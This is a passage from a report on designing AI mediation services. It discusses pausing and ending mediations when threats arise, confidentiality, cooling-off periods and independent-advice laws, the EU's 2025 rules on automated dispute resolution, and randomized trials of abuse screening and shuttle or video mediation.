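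Stopping a mediation should be easier than restarting it, because an unnecessary pause may delay the parties by an afternoon, while a missed threat may do one of them much more harm. Ordinary code outside the language model should enforce the pause by blocking offers and signatures, since a party might talk the model into continuing. Neither the stronger party nor any employee whose pay depends on settlements should ever be able to lift a pause. Some stops should bind even if both parties object. Under the 2005 standards, for example, a mediator must withdraw, regardless of the parties' wishes, if a conflict of interest might reasonably be viewed as undermining the mediation's integrity.

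In English family mediation, a human has to be involved from the start, and a text chatbot alone cannot meet the Family Mediation Council's standard for assessing participants. The Council expects a mediator to assess each participant separately, face to face where possible or otherwise by video. Voice-only calls are for people who have specific problems getting online video, and the mediator must record those problems.

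Some professional codes already limit what mediators may reveal when they end a mediation. An English family mediator who suspects that money-laundering rules may require a report must stop immediately without telling the participants why. The Ontario Association for Family Mediation (OAFM) warns mediators who end a mediation not to reveal anything to one person that could put the other at risk. An AI mediator could send both parties the same short notice whenever a mediation ends, saying only that it has ended and that the service never gives reasons.

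The timing of the notice could still give the tenant away, because the landlord will guess who caused it if it arrives two minutes after her private session. Routine breaks in every case and private sessions of similar length for both parties would make the guess less certain. The software should also let her choose when the notice goes out, within a limit, in case she needs to get somewhere safe first.

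An AI mediator should not invent an excuse for ending a mediation, such as a technical fault. Under the 2005 standards, a mediator must not knowingly misrepresent a material fact. The American Bar Association's Opinion 518, issued on October 15, 2025, repeats the point for lawyers who mediate, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Avoiding Misleading Mediator Communications*. Lawyers who represent a client have some license to exaggerate in negotiations, but the New York State Bar Association's *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* explains that a mediator has none. A policy of never giving the reason is honest, as long as the operator follows it in every case.

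**Confidential statements.** Under the 2005 standards, a mediator may not disclose what someone said in a private session, directly or indirectly, without that person's consent. The ban on indirect disclosure is hard for a language model to follow. If a model has read both sides' private messages in a rental dispute, the tenant's fear could influence the next offer it suggests to the landlord, even if it never mentions that fear. A safer design gives each party a separate copy of the model and lets only approved text pass between the copies. After the mediation ends, the operator should lock the private records and keep them out of training data.

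The default differs in England, where participants in family mediation generally share information openly unless they agree otherwise. Addresses, telephone numbers and information that could lead to harm are exceptions. An AI mediator's default should suit the place and type of dispute. The mediator should explain the limits of confidentiality before its first private question, and also that a human may read a party's answers if she reports a danger.

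The 2005 standards advise against fees that depend on a settlement, and the 2025 family standards prohibit them. For an AI service, the rule should cover the operator's contract with a company as well as the price each party pays. A party should never pay more for leaving early than for staying. A refund for unused time would help, but both parties should get it on the same terms so that it doesn't reveal who left.

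Pausing a mediation does not normally suspend the deadline for filing a lawsuit. Under the 2025 family standards, a mediator who terminates should minimize any resulting prejudice to the participants, and a missed filing deadline could be the worst prejudice. The software should ask about deadlines at intake and have a human check them. Where the law allows, it could invite both parties to sign a tolling agreement, which suspends the deadline while they mediate. If they don't sign one, the mediation should end early enough for either of them to file.

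The operator should also count pauses, referrals and terminations. In a code for mediation providers, the Council of Europe expects them to monitor performance and collect statistics on key indicators. Counts alone don't show whether the software stopped the right cases. To check that, the operator needs test disputes with known answers.

### A threat in a private session

Suppose the tenant in the deposit dispute tells the AI mediator in a private session that the landlord phoned her last night and said he knew her new address and she would regret taking him to court. She adds that she still wants to settle today because she needs the money.

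1. The software stops passing offers. The landlord sees the same notice that he would see at a routine break.
2. The AI mediator asks whether she is in immediate danger and whether anyone else can read her screen. It gives her emergency contacts but does not ask her to prove that the call took place.
3. A trained human receives her exact words, as the agreement to mediate said would happen, and contacts her by whatever means she says is safe.
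4. They discuss the risks of continuing, and the human asks what she wants. She could take a break to get advice, continue through a human mediator with no direct contact, or stop.
5. The human decides whether she can continue safely and freely. If not, the mediation ends, even though she would like to settle.
6. She gets information on small claims court, her filing deadline, legal aid and support services. The landlord gets information on the court and his own sources of help. Both receive the standard notice at a time that she has agreed to.
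7. The operator locks the record and refunds both parties. The human decides, with legal advice if necessary, whether anyone must or may report the threat.

The last step depends heavily on local rules. Mediation Magazine's *Safe Haven* reads the 2005 standards as forbidding disclosure, even to prevent harm, unless the parties agree or the law requires it. In Utah, a threat of bodily injury made in mediation is not privileged, so a court may hear about it. That exception would cover a threat the landlord typed into the mediation, but it is less clear whether it covers the tenant's private account of a phone call. It also doesn't require anyone to call the police. The American Arbitration Association says it will forward threats of violence to law enforcement. The tenant should know which rule applies before she confides in the software, because a visit from the police could make the landlord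 angrier.

A written promise of an honest reference could help a tenant who has been threatened with a bad one, but asking for it during the case would reveal to the landlord what she had said. The operator could avoid this by including a promise not to retaliate in every agreement to mediate, so that both parties sign it before anyone has complained.

### Three objections to stopping

Ending a mediation may leave the weaker party with no better option. The tenant threatened with a bad reference would lose $500 by stopping. Chitashvili adds that long litigation can seriously harm even a party with the stronger legal case. These are good reasons to try a pause, a human mediator or shuttle mediation before stopping, though they are weaker when continuing would put someone in physical danger. Ending the mediation without connecting the weaker party to help mostly protects the operator.

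Others will find it paternalistic to end a mediation that a competent adult wants to continue. The codes give her views considerable weight. Under the 2025 family standards, the mediator must ask each party privately whether they believe they will be safe and able to decide for themselves. The Family Mediation Council's mediators must discuss the risks so that she can make an informed decision, but they must end the mediation if they consider it unsafe, whatever she decides. It seems about right to leave the decision to her unless the mediation is unsafe. If the only risk is that she accepts too little money, an informed tenant should be free to do so. If she may be in physical danger, her stated wish to continue is less reliable, because a frightened person might say the same to avoid provoking the other party. A human should make the judgment about safety after talking to her, and will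 sometimes get it wrong.

A powerful party may also provoke a termination on purpose. If threats reliably end the mediation, a landlord holding the deposit can threaten the tenant to delay the outcome. He may also get a cheaper settlement later if she has to borrow money while she waits for a hearing. OAFM warns mediators about "legal bullying", in which someone uses the legal system or mediation to inflict delay or trauma on a survivor of abuse.

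The codes do little to deter a party from using threats to end a mediation and delay payment. A mediator who doesn't investigate threats can't easily punish them, and confidentiality generally prevents the mediator from telling a court who was to blame. The AI system's operator would do better to make delay less profitable from the start, which doesn't require deciding who was at fault. For example, its terms could require a landlord to return any undisputed part of a tenant's deposit before the mediation begins. The operator should also check whether the same company's cases keep ending after its opponents report threats.

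### When leaving is expensive

In England, people who want a court order in certain family cases must first attend a meeting about mediation unless they are exempt. Mediation itself is voluntary, so they can refuse it after hearing the options. This requirement is fairly light, and the private assessment may help a frightened party. Mediation Magazine expresses more concern about jurisdictions that require mediation itself in disputes where threats are likely, because a party who feels intimidated may be unable to decide freely.

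A contract can restrict withdrawal more than professional codes do. Suppose a company's terms require customers to mediate before they sue. If one session satisfies the clause, a customer can attend, leave and file her claim. If mediation must continue until the mediator declares an impasse, she has to wait for the company's chosen software to declare one before she may sue. Being able to leave the session is of little use to her if leaving breaches the contract. The terms should say that either party's withdrawal satisfies the requirement, and the software should immediately issue a dated certificate that doesn't say who left. Whether a court would accept the certificate, or enforce the clause at all, is a question of law.

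Delay can make the right to withdraw just as hard to use. The tenant may be free to leave but unable to wait three months for a hearing. The operator can shorten that wait by letting her prepare and file her court claim during the mediation, so that she keeps her place in the queue. To test whether parties can use the right in practice, an evaluator could follow those who leave and record how long they wait for a hearing, what they spend in the meantime and whether the other side retaliates.

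## Legal rules: independent advice and cooling-off periods before an agreement binds

A signed settlement is a contract, and unless the other side agrees to release her, a party who wants to undo it usually needs a court. Suppose the tenant in the deposit dispute signs for $950, and a friend tells her the next morning that she had a strong case. Having misjudged her case probably won't be enough to free her from the settlement. Some legislatures protect people in her position by requiring warnings, a waiting period or an independent adviser before a settlement binds.

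### Why a signed settlement is hard to undo

Welsh (2001), in *The Thinning Vision of Self-Determination in Court-Connected Mediation*, reports that American courts favor settlements and presume that a signature expresses free will. A party who asks to be released from a settlement because of coercion therefore has to prove it, and feeling pressured isn't enough. When parties complained about judges who had presided over their settlement conferences, courts generally refused to find coercion without outright threats or sanctions.

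Undue influence means unfair persuasion by someone who dominates a party or whom the party has reason to trust. It requires no threat, so it looks easier to prove, but the argument failed in *Olam v. Congress Mortgage Co.*, a 1999 federal case in California. The plaintiff said that the mediation ran from nine in the morning until one the next morning, that she was hungry and in considerable pain, and that she neither read nor understood what she signed. She also said she understood the mediator to stress that she could lose both her homes at trial. The court held that even if all of this was true, it did not amount to excessive pressure.

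A party also has trouble getting evidence of pressure, because it happened in a confidential session and the main witness is the mediator. The judge in *Olam* noted that mediators may be defensive when someone accuses them of overlooking a party's distress. An AI mediator would at least leave a full transcript, but its operator would hold it, confidentiality rules might keep it out of court, and it would not include a threatening phone call from the landlord.

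### Minnesota's warnings

Under the Minnesota Civil Mediation Act, part of the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 572. Arbitration; Mediation*, a mediated settlement normally binds only if it says that it is binding and records three written warnings. The warnings are that the mediator has no duty to protect the parties' interests or explain their legal rights, that signing may harm those rights, and that anyone unsure of their rights should consult a lawyer before signing.

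These warnings take almost no effort to give, but a strict rule about wording can make a deal unenforceable even when nobody needed protection from it. *Haghighi v. Russian-American Broadcasting Co*, a 1998 decision by the state's Supreme Court published on FindLaw, concerns a supplier of Russian-language radio programs and a local distributor. After a full day of mediation, their lawyers wrote out fourteen terms by hand because the supplier's representative had a plane to catch. Both sides had received the warnings in writing beforehand and signed every page, but the lawyers forgot to include the sentence saying that the document was binding. The court held it unenforceable, although the distributor wanted to keep the deal.

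The Minnesota Legislature's *A bill for an act relating to civil mediation* amended the rule, and the current Act also accepts a settlement if the parties "were otherwise advised" of the same points. Software would always include the missing sentence. But it could also show the warnings so routinely that parties click past them, which the Act would apparently allow.

Debtors and creditors get more protection because their settlement does not bind them until 72 hours after both have signed, and either may withdraw in that time. The Act also suspends filing deadlines from the date of the agreement to mediate until 20 days after someone gives formal notice that the mediation has ended. A party who takes a few days to think therefore doesn't risk losing her right to sue.

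### Time to think, or an actual adviser

Congress went further for older workers in 1990. Employers often offer severance pay in return for a promise not to sue. Under the Older Workers Benefit Protection Act, a worker can give up a federal age-discrimination claim only if the waiver is "knowing and voluntary" (Federal Register, 1998). The employer must advise her in writing to consult a lawyer and give her at least 21 days to consider the waiver, or 45 days in a program for a group of employees, according to the statutory text in J. J. Keller's *Waiver of rights or claims*. After signing, she has at least seven days to revoke the waiver, and it has no effect until they have passed. The waiver must also use language she can understand, refer explicitly to the rights she is giving up, and provide payment beyond what the employer already owed her, according to a court opinion published by Justia.

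Welsh notes that the worker must get a "reasonable period of time" to consider a waiver in a settlement agreement. If the parties later dispute the waiver's validity, the side relying on it has the burden of proof. This reverses the position of the plaintiff in *Olam*, and may help a weaker party more than the waiting period does.

But parties don't have to use the time they are given. *Age law saves employer in lawsuit having zero to do with age*, by the employers' law firm Constangy, describes an employee, Nancy, who signed before her 45 days were up, apparently saw no lawyer and did not revoke. The court held her to the agreement. The protections she didn't use helped her employer, because they were evidence that she had signed knowingly. An AI mediator's operator should likewise expect each of the software's safeguards that a party ignores to make the settlement harder to challenge later.

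In Great Britain, an employee generally can't sign away statutory employment claims without receiving advice. Section 203 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* makes such an agreement void unless it is in writing, relates to the particular proceedings and names the adviser. The employee must also have had advice from a "relevant independent adviser" on the agreement's terms and effect, especially its effect on her ability to go to an employment tribunal. The adviser must have insurance or a professional indemnity that covers the employee's losses from bad advice.

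The adviser can be a qualified lawyer, or a trade union official or advice-centre worker whose organization has certified them as competent. The adviser cannot work for the employer or act for it in the matter. Section 203 sets no minimum time for thinking, and it doesn't require an adviser when an official conciliation officer has taken action in the case. That exception doesn't cover an ordinary mediator, and there is no obvious reason why it would cover an AI mediator.

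The European Union's *Directive 2013/11/EU* (2013) covers out-of-court procedures for disputes between consumers and traders. Under Article 9, the parties must be told that they don't need a lawyer but may seek independent advice at any stage. If the procedure works by proposing a solution, they must also be told, before accepting it, that they are free to refuse, that they can still go to court, that a court might decide differently, and what legal effect acceptance will have. They then get "a reasonable period of time to reflect".

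The Directive doesn't specify how long a reasonable period is. The period for reflection comes before consent, so Article 9 gives a consumer who regrets the deal afterwards no right to cancel it.

| Law | Before the party signs | After she signs |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, most civil disputes | Written warnings, or equivalent advice | No general right to cancel; 72 hours for debtors and creditors |
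| US age-discrimination waivers | Written advice to see a lawyer; 21 or 45 days to consider | Seven days to revoke |
| Great Britain, employment claims | Advice from a named, insured and independent adviser | No right to cancel in section 203 |
| EU, consumer disputes | Information on alternatives and legal effect; reasonable time to reflect | No right to cancel in Article 9 |

The British rule is the most useful for the tenant who underestimates her claim, because someone competent has to look at her actual agreement. The American rule gives her more time to find such a person, but she has to make the effort and pay the bill herself. She can learn from Minnesota's warnings that she may have a problem, but not whether she has one.

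### What the EU's 2025 Directive adds

None of these laws had AI mediators in mind. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025), which amends the 2013 Directive, deals with automation directly. Its new Article 5(2)(d) has these parts:

- The duties apply "where automated means are used in the ADR decision-making process".
- The dispute-resolution body must tell the parties "in advance, in a clear, comprehensible and easily accessible way about their use".
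- Either side has "the right to request that the outcome of the ADR procedure be reviewed".
- The reviewer must be "a natural person from the ADR entity meeting the requirements of Article 6(1)".

Article 6(1) covers expertise, independence and impartiality. Under Article 5(2), the body must also inform the parties of their right to a review.

The rules apply to disputes over sales and service contracts between a trader and a consumer living in the EU, including contracts in which the consumer provides personal data instead of paying. They cover procedures that impose a solution, propose one, or only bring the parties together to find an amicable one, so mediation is included. They do not cover disputes between two traders or between divorcing spouses. A landlord with several dozen flats might be a trader, but it is less clear whether a tenancy is a service contract for this purpose. The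 duties fall on ADR entities, the bodies that national authorities list, so a private AI mediation service that never sought a listing would appear not to be bound by them.

EU governments must pass the necessary national laws by March 20, 2028, and apply them from September 20, 2028. They may give consumers stronger protection (Kaztaridou, 2025, *EU modernises consumer dispute resolution*).

A recital in the Directive's explanatory introduction describes the decision-making process as actions that influence whether the body takes a case or the outcome. Purely administrative or technical tasks don't count. An AI mediator that proposes a refund of €200 is probably covered, while one that only books appointments is not. Software that rewrites the parties' angry messages is a harder case, because softening a threat to sue can affect the outcome even if no one makes a decision.

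Under a negotiating draft from the Council of the European Union, automated means would assist the people in charge of a procedure "but not replace them". The final text omits this wording. A body may therefore be able to let software run a consumer mediation by itself, as long as the body gives notice and provides a human reviewer on request.

### Review after consent

Suppose a shop offers a customer €200 for a broken washing machine that cost €600. She accepts the AI mediator's proposal on Sunday evening and asks for a human review on Monday. The reviewer concludes that the shop probably owed her the full price.

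A mediation ends in a contract between the customer and the shop, not a decision by the software that a reviewer could replace with a better one. The Directive has no rule that a request for review suspends the contract or that the reviewer may cancel it, and it sets no deadline for the request. Unless national law or the body's own rules fill these gaps, the customer may be correctly told that she made a bad bargain and still be bound by it.

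A reviewer who looks only at the outcome can also miss a hidden threat, such as the landlord's threat of a bad reference.

The review would help much more if it took place before consent. The 2013 Directive already gives the parties time to reflect when a procedure proposes a solution, and the body could use that time for the review. The software would show the proposed terms alongside an explanation of the right to a human review, and block acceptance until any review had finished. National legislatures could require this, but an operator could also do it without a legal requirement.

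### Welsh's cooling-off proposal

Welsh proposed that no mediated settlement in a court-connected program, oral or written, should bind the parties until three days after they agree, and that they should not be able to waive the delay. Welsh was concerned about "muscle mediation", in which mediators attack the parties' cases and push particular terms to get a settlement. The article deals mainly with civil disputes outside family law.

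The proposal is meant to give a party who yielded under pressure time to recover and withdraw. It is also meant to make pressure less useful to mediators, since a party they wear down may withdraw during the cooling-off period. Mediators could still give frank opinions, but they would have a reason to make sure that both parties really wanted the deal.

Welsh considered requiring mediators to prove that they had not coerced anyone, but thought this would discourage people from becoming mediators, lead to lawsuits about mediation and destroy confidentiality. A cooling-off period avoids these problems because a party can withdraw without proving anything.

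By 2001, besides Minnesota's rule for debtors, Florida had a ten-day cooling-off period for family mediation and California had a three-day one for disputes over earthquake insurance. Florida's period applied only if lawyers had not accompanied the parties, and California's only if the policyholder's lawyer had neither attended nor signed the agreement. Welsh's version would apply even to parties with lawyers.

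One objection is that cooling-off periods became common for doorstep sales, where a salesman arrives unexpectedly, whereas parties to a court-connected mediation prepare for it and usually bring lawyers. Welsh replies that some mediators describe their own work as "selling" a settlement. This reply is even stronger for online mediation, where a party may be alone on her phone with no lawyer.

People settle partly to be finished with a dispute, and a deal that can be cancelled doesn't give them that. The landlord might hold back $100 from his best offer in case the tenant cancels and asks for more. A right to cancel is more dangerous for the weaker party when both sides have it. The landlord can then let the tenant spend three days planning around $1,350, withdraw, and offer $1,200. Minnesota's 72-hour rule has this weakness, since the creditor can withdraw too.

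The American age-discrimination rule lets only the worker revoke. In disputes with a landlord, employer or company, an AI mediator should normally give only the weaker party that right and bind the stronger side as soon as both have signed. A landlord, for example, would lose some certainty, but only for a few days.

*Cooling-off periods in Victoria*, an Australian government study from Consumer Affairs Victoria, lists delay among the drawbacks of cooling-off periods, along with paperwork and moral hazard, which here means that people may take less care over a decision they can reverse. The delay would cost the tenant little. If waiting three months for a hearing would cost her $200 in borrowing, waiting three days would cost about $7. The delay matters more if she needs the money that evening, which is another reason for the landlord to return any undisputed amount before the mediation starts.

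These objections justify a short period and a one-sided right to cancel, but they don't seem strong enough to reject cooling-off periods altogether. Reilly (2023) makes the more modest proposal that court-connected mediation include a standard explanation of the parties' rights and information about cooling-off periods. Courts could adopt this more easily, but the information about cooling-off periods would help only parties who have a right to cancel.

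### How often people cancel

The greater doubt is whether people would use the right to cancel. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, surveyed American businesses that had to let customers cancel, usually within three days, and found that few customers did. Of the sellers who gave only a written notice, 53% said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told buyers about the right. Only five of the businesses reported losing more than 10% of their customers to cancellations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014).

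Older studies that Sovern reviews found much the same. In 1981, researchers for the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, surveyed more than 1,400 consumers. None of those with a right to cancel under the agency's three-day rule reported using it, although about 80% of the buyers said they had known of the right before they agreed. In a second survey that year, sales executives estimated that customers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days.

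Low use could mean that the right is useless, or that it has stopped sellers from pushing bad deals. Sovern acknowledges both readings in Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024). The 2014 article is more skeptical, because a seller who almost never loses a sale has little to fear from the rule. These surveys can't settle the question because they didn't compare similar buyers with and without the right. The sellers who mentioned the right aloud may also have differed from the others in ways that affected cancellations.

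In the 1981 consumer survey, about 82% of buyers received their purchase only after the three days had passed, so they could hardly have known that it was disappointing. The tenant, by contrast, already has everything she needs to find out whether $950 is too low, if she can show the settlement to someone who knows the law. Without that advice, a cooling-off period is probably worth little to her. Even with advice, she may not want a confrontation. Among the few less satisfied buyers in the survey, 27% said they had not acted because they didn't want to offend the salesperson.

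Asking people to confirm an agreement may work better than waiting for them to object. Harrison reports in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* that customers with a cooling-off period did not change their minds even when they considered the alternative better. Around 30% responded only when the seller asked whether they still wanted to opt in.

### Building the delay into an AI mediator

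The right cooling-off period depends on the dispute, since three days is too short to value a pension and three weeks is far too long to wait for a $60 refund. The software could set the delay by comparing the amount at stake with the weaker party's income, and lengthen it when she is giving up a home, a job or a right that she can't easily get back. The periods below are a starting point. The first two rows are judgments that an operator should test, and the waiting times in the last row come from the American rule on age-discrimination waivers.

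| What is at stake | Time to consider | Time to cancel | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a week's income and no lasting rights | Overnight | Three days | Free written information |
| Up to a month's income, as in the deposit dispute | Three days | Three days | Free human adviser on request |
| More than that, or a home, job or pension | 21 days | Seven days | Human adviser required, and active confirmation at the end |

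The offer must stay open while the tenant considers it, or the landlord can defeat the delay by making an offer that expires at midnight. She may sign early, but nobody should be able to waive the time to cancel, because a repeat player would then put the waiver in its standard terms.

Before she signs, the software should show her on one screen what she is giving up. In the deposit dispute it might read: "You will receive $950. You will lose the right to sue for the other $1,050. A court could award you anything from nothing to $2,000. This mediator does not represent you. You can cancel until 6 p.m. on Friday." Given Sovern's results, the software should also read this aloud or have a person do so. A synthetic voice may not work as well as a human one. The software should then ask her to explain the deal in her own words.

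Cancelling should take no more steps than signing did, and the weaker party should not have to give a reason or hear the AI mediator argue for the deal. The software should remind her the day before the cooling-off period ends. A small settlement can still take effect if she doesn't reply, because many fair agreements would otherwise lapse when someone forgot to respond. The largest settlements should bind only if she actively confirms them.

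Cancelling an agreement can expose a frightened party. If only the tenant can cancel, the landlord will know that she did. Giving both sides the right and reporting only that "the agreement did not take effect" hides her choice better, though in a two-person dispute he may still guess. A two-sided right also lets him withdraw strategically, but it seems better in family disputes, where fear is the greater worry. The operator should set the cancellation rule for a whole category of cases, so that the type of agreement doesn't reveal what someone said during screening.

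To test whether a right to cancel works, an evaluator could recruit people for paid mock disputes, let them agree to terms, and then give some of them reliable information that they could have done much better elsewhere. If those people still don't cancel, the right isn't working. An evaluator can learn much less from the cancellation rate alone. The evaluator could vary one feature at a time, such as a spoken notice or a request to confirm.

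### Who pays for the adviser

At the equal split of $1,350, the tenant is only $250 better off than she would be in court, so an hour with a lawyer at $300 would cost more than she gains. The hour would be worth paying for if she were about to accept $950 and the advice got her $1,350, but she can't tell beforehand whether she is in that position. Most people in small disputes will therefore reasonably skip the lawyer.

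Employees can get some advice for free. *Settlement Agreements* (2021), from Acas, the British employment conciliation service, directs them to the Acas helpline, their union, a local Citizens Advice bureau or an employment lawyer. Advice from these sources doesn't always satisfy section 203, which requires a named adviser who is covered against claims for mistakes. The section doesn't count an advice-centre worker as independent if the employee pays for the advice, but it doesn't prohibit the employer from paying a lawyer who acts only for the employee.

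An AI mediation service could charge the landlord or company a fixed fee per case and put part of it into an advice fund. The tenant would choose her adviser from a list that neither the landlord nor the operator's sales staff controls. The adviser would get the same fee whether the tenant signed the settlement or refused it. Since advisers on the list depend on the operator for work, someone independent of the operator should check a sample of their advice, especially from any adviser who approves nearly every settlement.

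### Whether a second AI system could be the adviser

A second AI system could read the draft agreement at eleven at night, at almost no cost. It might well flag that $950 is low for a tenant with a good claim. *Do You Believe in Magic* (Welsh, 2017) recommends online technology that gives parties information before mediation and lets them analyze their own position.

Under section 203, such a system can't be the adviser, because every category in the section describes a person and the system has neither a professional license nor insurance. A lawyer could use AI to prepare the advice if she gives it herself and takes responsibility for it. The other laws are looser. In the US, the employer must tell an older worker to consult a lawyer, but the worker can ask a chatbot instead and the waiver may still be valid. The EU's 2013 Directive mentions "independent advice" without defining an adviser's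 qualifications, so it is debatable whether software could provide it.

An AI adviser may not be independent even where the law allows one. If it runs on the same underlying model as the mediator, both may misread a clause in the same way, and the adviser's confirmation would reassure the tenant for no good reason. An adviser supplied by the operator might also favor settlement. The tenant should be able to choose a system from a different developer, and nothing she tells it should reach the mediator or the landlord.

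For now, an operator should describe what a second AI system provides as "information" and keep the word "advice" for what comes from someone who is liable for mistakes. In small disputes, that information is still much better than nothing, which is what most tenants would otherwise have. An evaluator could test the system on draft settlements whose fair value experts have already estimated, including some good ones, because a system that objects to everything would be as useless to a tenant as one that approves everything.

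## Trials of abuse screening and of keeping the parties apart

A lawyer who reads the tenant's draft settlement won't find the landlord's threat in it, so someone has to ask the tenant whether she was threatened. Family mediators have the most experience of asking such questions, because many of their clients are leaving violent relationships. Researchers have tested some of the mediators' methods in randomized trials, assigning cases to different procedures by chance so that a difference in results probably comes from the procedures rather than the people.

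### How mediators screen

A mediator who screens for abuse asks each party in private whether they fear the other and whether particular acts have occurred, such as pushing or reading the other's messages. After both interviews, the mediator decides whether to mediate in the usual way, adapt the process or refuse the case, and may change that decision if later answers reveal a new threat.

People who have lived with abuse often don't call it that, so the wording of screening questions matters. *Detecting Intimate Partner Violence in Family and Divorce Mediation* (Ballard, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues, 2011) describes earlier research on couples in marital therapy. Only 6% of the wives mentioned violence when they listed their main marital problems. When an interviewer asked each spouse separately whether there was physical abuse or violence, 44% of the wives reported it, and 53% did so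 on a checklist of specific acts. Most of the increase came from asking directly and in private.

The Mediator's Assessment of Safety Issues and Concerns (MASIC) is an interview built on the same idea. *Detection of Intimate Partner Violence and Recommendation for Joint Family Mediation* (Rossi, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues, 2015) describes its 37 questions about specific behavior, which cover physical and sexual violence, threats, stalking, psychological abuse and coercive control. The interviewer records whether each act ever happened and how often in the past year, then asks about injuries, fear and weapons. Parties report only what the other person did, because admitting to their own behavior could incriminate them.

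*Mediator's Assessment of Safety Issues and Concerns (MASIC)* (Pokman, Rossi and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of the interview with 391 clients at three clinics in the United States and Australia. The interview had excellent internal consistency, meaning that a person's answers to related questions tend to agree. This doesn't establish accuracy, since someone too frightened to tell the truth can consistently deny abuse. Mediators can also use a short form, the MASIC-S, for which Applegate (2024) wrote *Comprehensive Guidance for Using the MASIC-S*.

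The Family Mediation Council's *Mediation Screening and Assessment Resource (MSAR)*, a 2025 consultation draft, combines conversation with fixed questions. The mediator first asks about the relationship in general, including whether the person could disagree with their ex-partner and what happened when they did. The mediator then asks about six kinds of behavior: harassment or intimidation, physical abuse, sexual violence, emotional abuse, isolation and financial abuse. For each, the mediator gives examples, records whether it happened often, sometimes or never, and asks whether it has got worse lately. The mediator must ask these questions even if nothing so far has suggested abuse.

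Three more questions identify a high risk of harm. Has the ex-partner ever intentionally hurt the person physically? Has the ex-partner ever threatened to kill them, and did they believe it? Are they currently afraid that the ex-partner will physically harm them or their children? Answering yes to all three rules out mediation. If the person answers yes to the first two and no to the third, the Family Mediation Council still treats this as a serious warning, because some people have lived with fear for so long that it seems normal.

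At the start of each later session, the mediator asks whether anything has happened since the last one that would make mediation harder or unsafe. The mediator also watches for a party who becomes withdrawn or agrees to something very suddenly. If there has been violence or a threat of violence since the last session, the mediation must end.

A developer could program the three-question rule in minutes, but using it alone to screen for abuse would be dangerous. If a man controls his ex-wife's money and reads her messages but has never hit her, the answers to all three questions might be no. The longer list of behaviors would identify this abuse, but the Council leaves decisions based on that list to the mediator's judgment.

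Both sets of questions are about couples, but the method works in other disputes. In the deposit dispute, the mediator could ask the tenant, "Has the landlord, or anyone acting for him, told you what will happen if you go to court?" She might answer yes even if she would answer no to "Do you feel intimidated?" A developer who writes new questions should have both mediators and survivors of abuse review them. *Mediator and Survivor Perspectives on Screening for Intimate Partner Abuse* found that mediators paid less attention than survivors did to several concerns that survivors considered central.

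### Two trials of screening questions

Ballard and colleagues studied 61 cases at two mediation clinics in Indiana, where law students mediated most of the cases. In every case, the mediators did the clinics' standard checks, which included reading court records, asking about the history of conflict, and asking whether the parents were comfortable sitting in the same room. In 30 cases, chosen at random, both parents also filled in a one-page questionnaire about specific acts in the past year. The researchers did not show the answers to the mediators, and told the parents so. The study excluded guardianship cases, cases without children under 18, and cases in which either parent declined to take part.

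At least one parent reported physical violence in 20 of the 30 cases. The mediators marked 11 of those 20 as having no violence, six as violent and three as uncertain. In the ten cases where neither parent reported physical violence, they marked none as violent and two as uncertain.

Some of the mediators who were unsure already had good evidence of violence. Several knew of a protective order, and one had heard a woman say that her husband used to hit her. They may have hesitated to call an old or disputed incident "violence." Software could avoid this problem by recording what the party reported, with dates, and letting a trained person decide whether it counts as violence.

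The randomized comparison found no benefit from the questionnaire. Ballard and colleagues expected parents who had filled it in to tell their mediators more. But the mediators suspected violence, or were unsure, in 11 of the 30 questionnaire cases and 15 of the 31 others, a difference that could easily be chance. In practice, a screening form is of little use unless its answers reach someone who can act on them.

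Rossi and colleagues ran a larger trial at a court mediation program in Washington, D.C. Staff interviewed 741 people separately, about a third of them by phone. The researchers randomly assigned each case to the MASIC or to the program's existing screen, which had broad questions such as "Has there been violence in your relationship?" They excluded disputes between relatives, as well as the four same-sex couples, who were too few to analyze.

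| What people reported | Broad questions | MASIC |
|---|---|---|
| Physical violence, everyone | 38.8% | 55.4% |
| Physical violence, women | 52.2% | 59.5% |
| Physical violence, men | 25.0% | 51.1% |
| Injury | 12.3% | 36.4% |
| Fear | 16.9% | 40.0% |
| Use or display of a weapon | 10.4% | 13.4% |
| Cases with three or four of these risk factors | 26% | 53% |

The specific questions clearly led more people to report violence, but most of the increase came from men. Women were almost as likely to report violence when asked the broad question. The differences in reported injury and fear were large partly because the MASIC covers scratches and past fear, while the broad screen covers only "serious" injury and present fear. Each screen had just one question about weapons, and the difference in answers was not statistically significant.

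Better detection did not lead the program to turn away significantly more cases overall. The officer who made the final decision advised against joint mediation, with both parties in the same room, in about 27% of cases after the MASIC, compared with 22% after the broad screen. High-risk cases that were turned away made up 21% of all cases after the MASIC, compared with 11% after the broad screen. But high-risk cases that still went forward for joint mediation also made up a larger share, about 32% compared with 15%.

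Some of those decisions may have been right. The parties had been apart for nearly four years on average, and the researchers' count of risk factors gave an old incident the same weight as a recent one. The officer also had no tested rule to apply, because nobody had worked out which MASIC answers should rule out mediation. The developer of an AI screen built on the MASIC would have to develop and test such a rule.

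On the full MASIC, 94% of people reported some kind of abuse and 85% reported coercive control. Software that flagged every such report would send almost every couple to a human, so it would have little advantage over having humans do all the interviews.

### Shuttle mediation, video mediation and court

When a mediator finds abuse, keeping the parties apart may allow mediation to continue. Holtzworth-Munroe, Beck and colleagues (2021) tested this at the same Washington program in *Intimate Partner Violence (IPV) and Family Dispute Resolution*. They randomly assigned 196 cases in which parents had reported high levels of violence, sending 67 back to court, 64 to shuttle mediation and 65 to video mediation.

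In shuttle mediation, the mediator walked between the parents' rooms. In video mediation, the parents and the mediator each sat in a separate room of the same building and could see and hear each other on a screen. The mediator regularly asked whether each parent was comfortable continuing, and either parent could turn off the video equipment.

Many couples could not take part. Shack (2021), in *For Family Cases Involving Reports of Intimate Partner Violence*, lists the exclusions:

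- cases with an open child-abuse case or an immediate danger that required emergency help
- parents who lived too far away, were in prison or had a criminal case that would interfere
- parents whom staff judged unable to mediate, for instance because of acute psychosis
- same-sex couples, because there were too few to study

Both parents also had to consent independently, knowing they had a two-thirds chance of mediating. The results therefore leave out some of the most dangerous cases, as well as parents who were too frightened to try mediation. They also leave out victims the initial screening missed, because only couples who reported serious violence could enter the trial.

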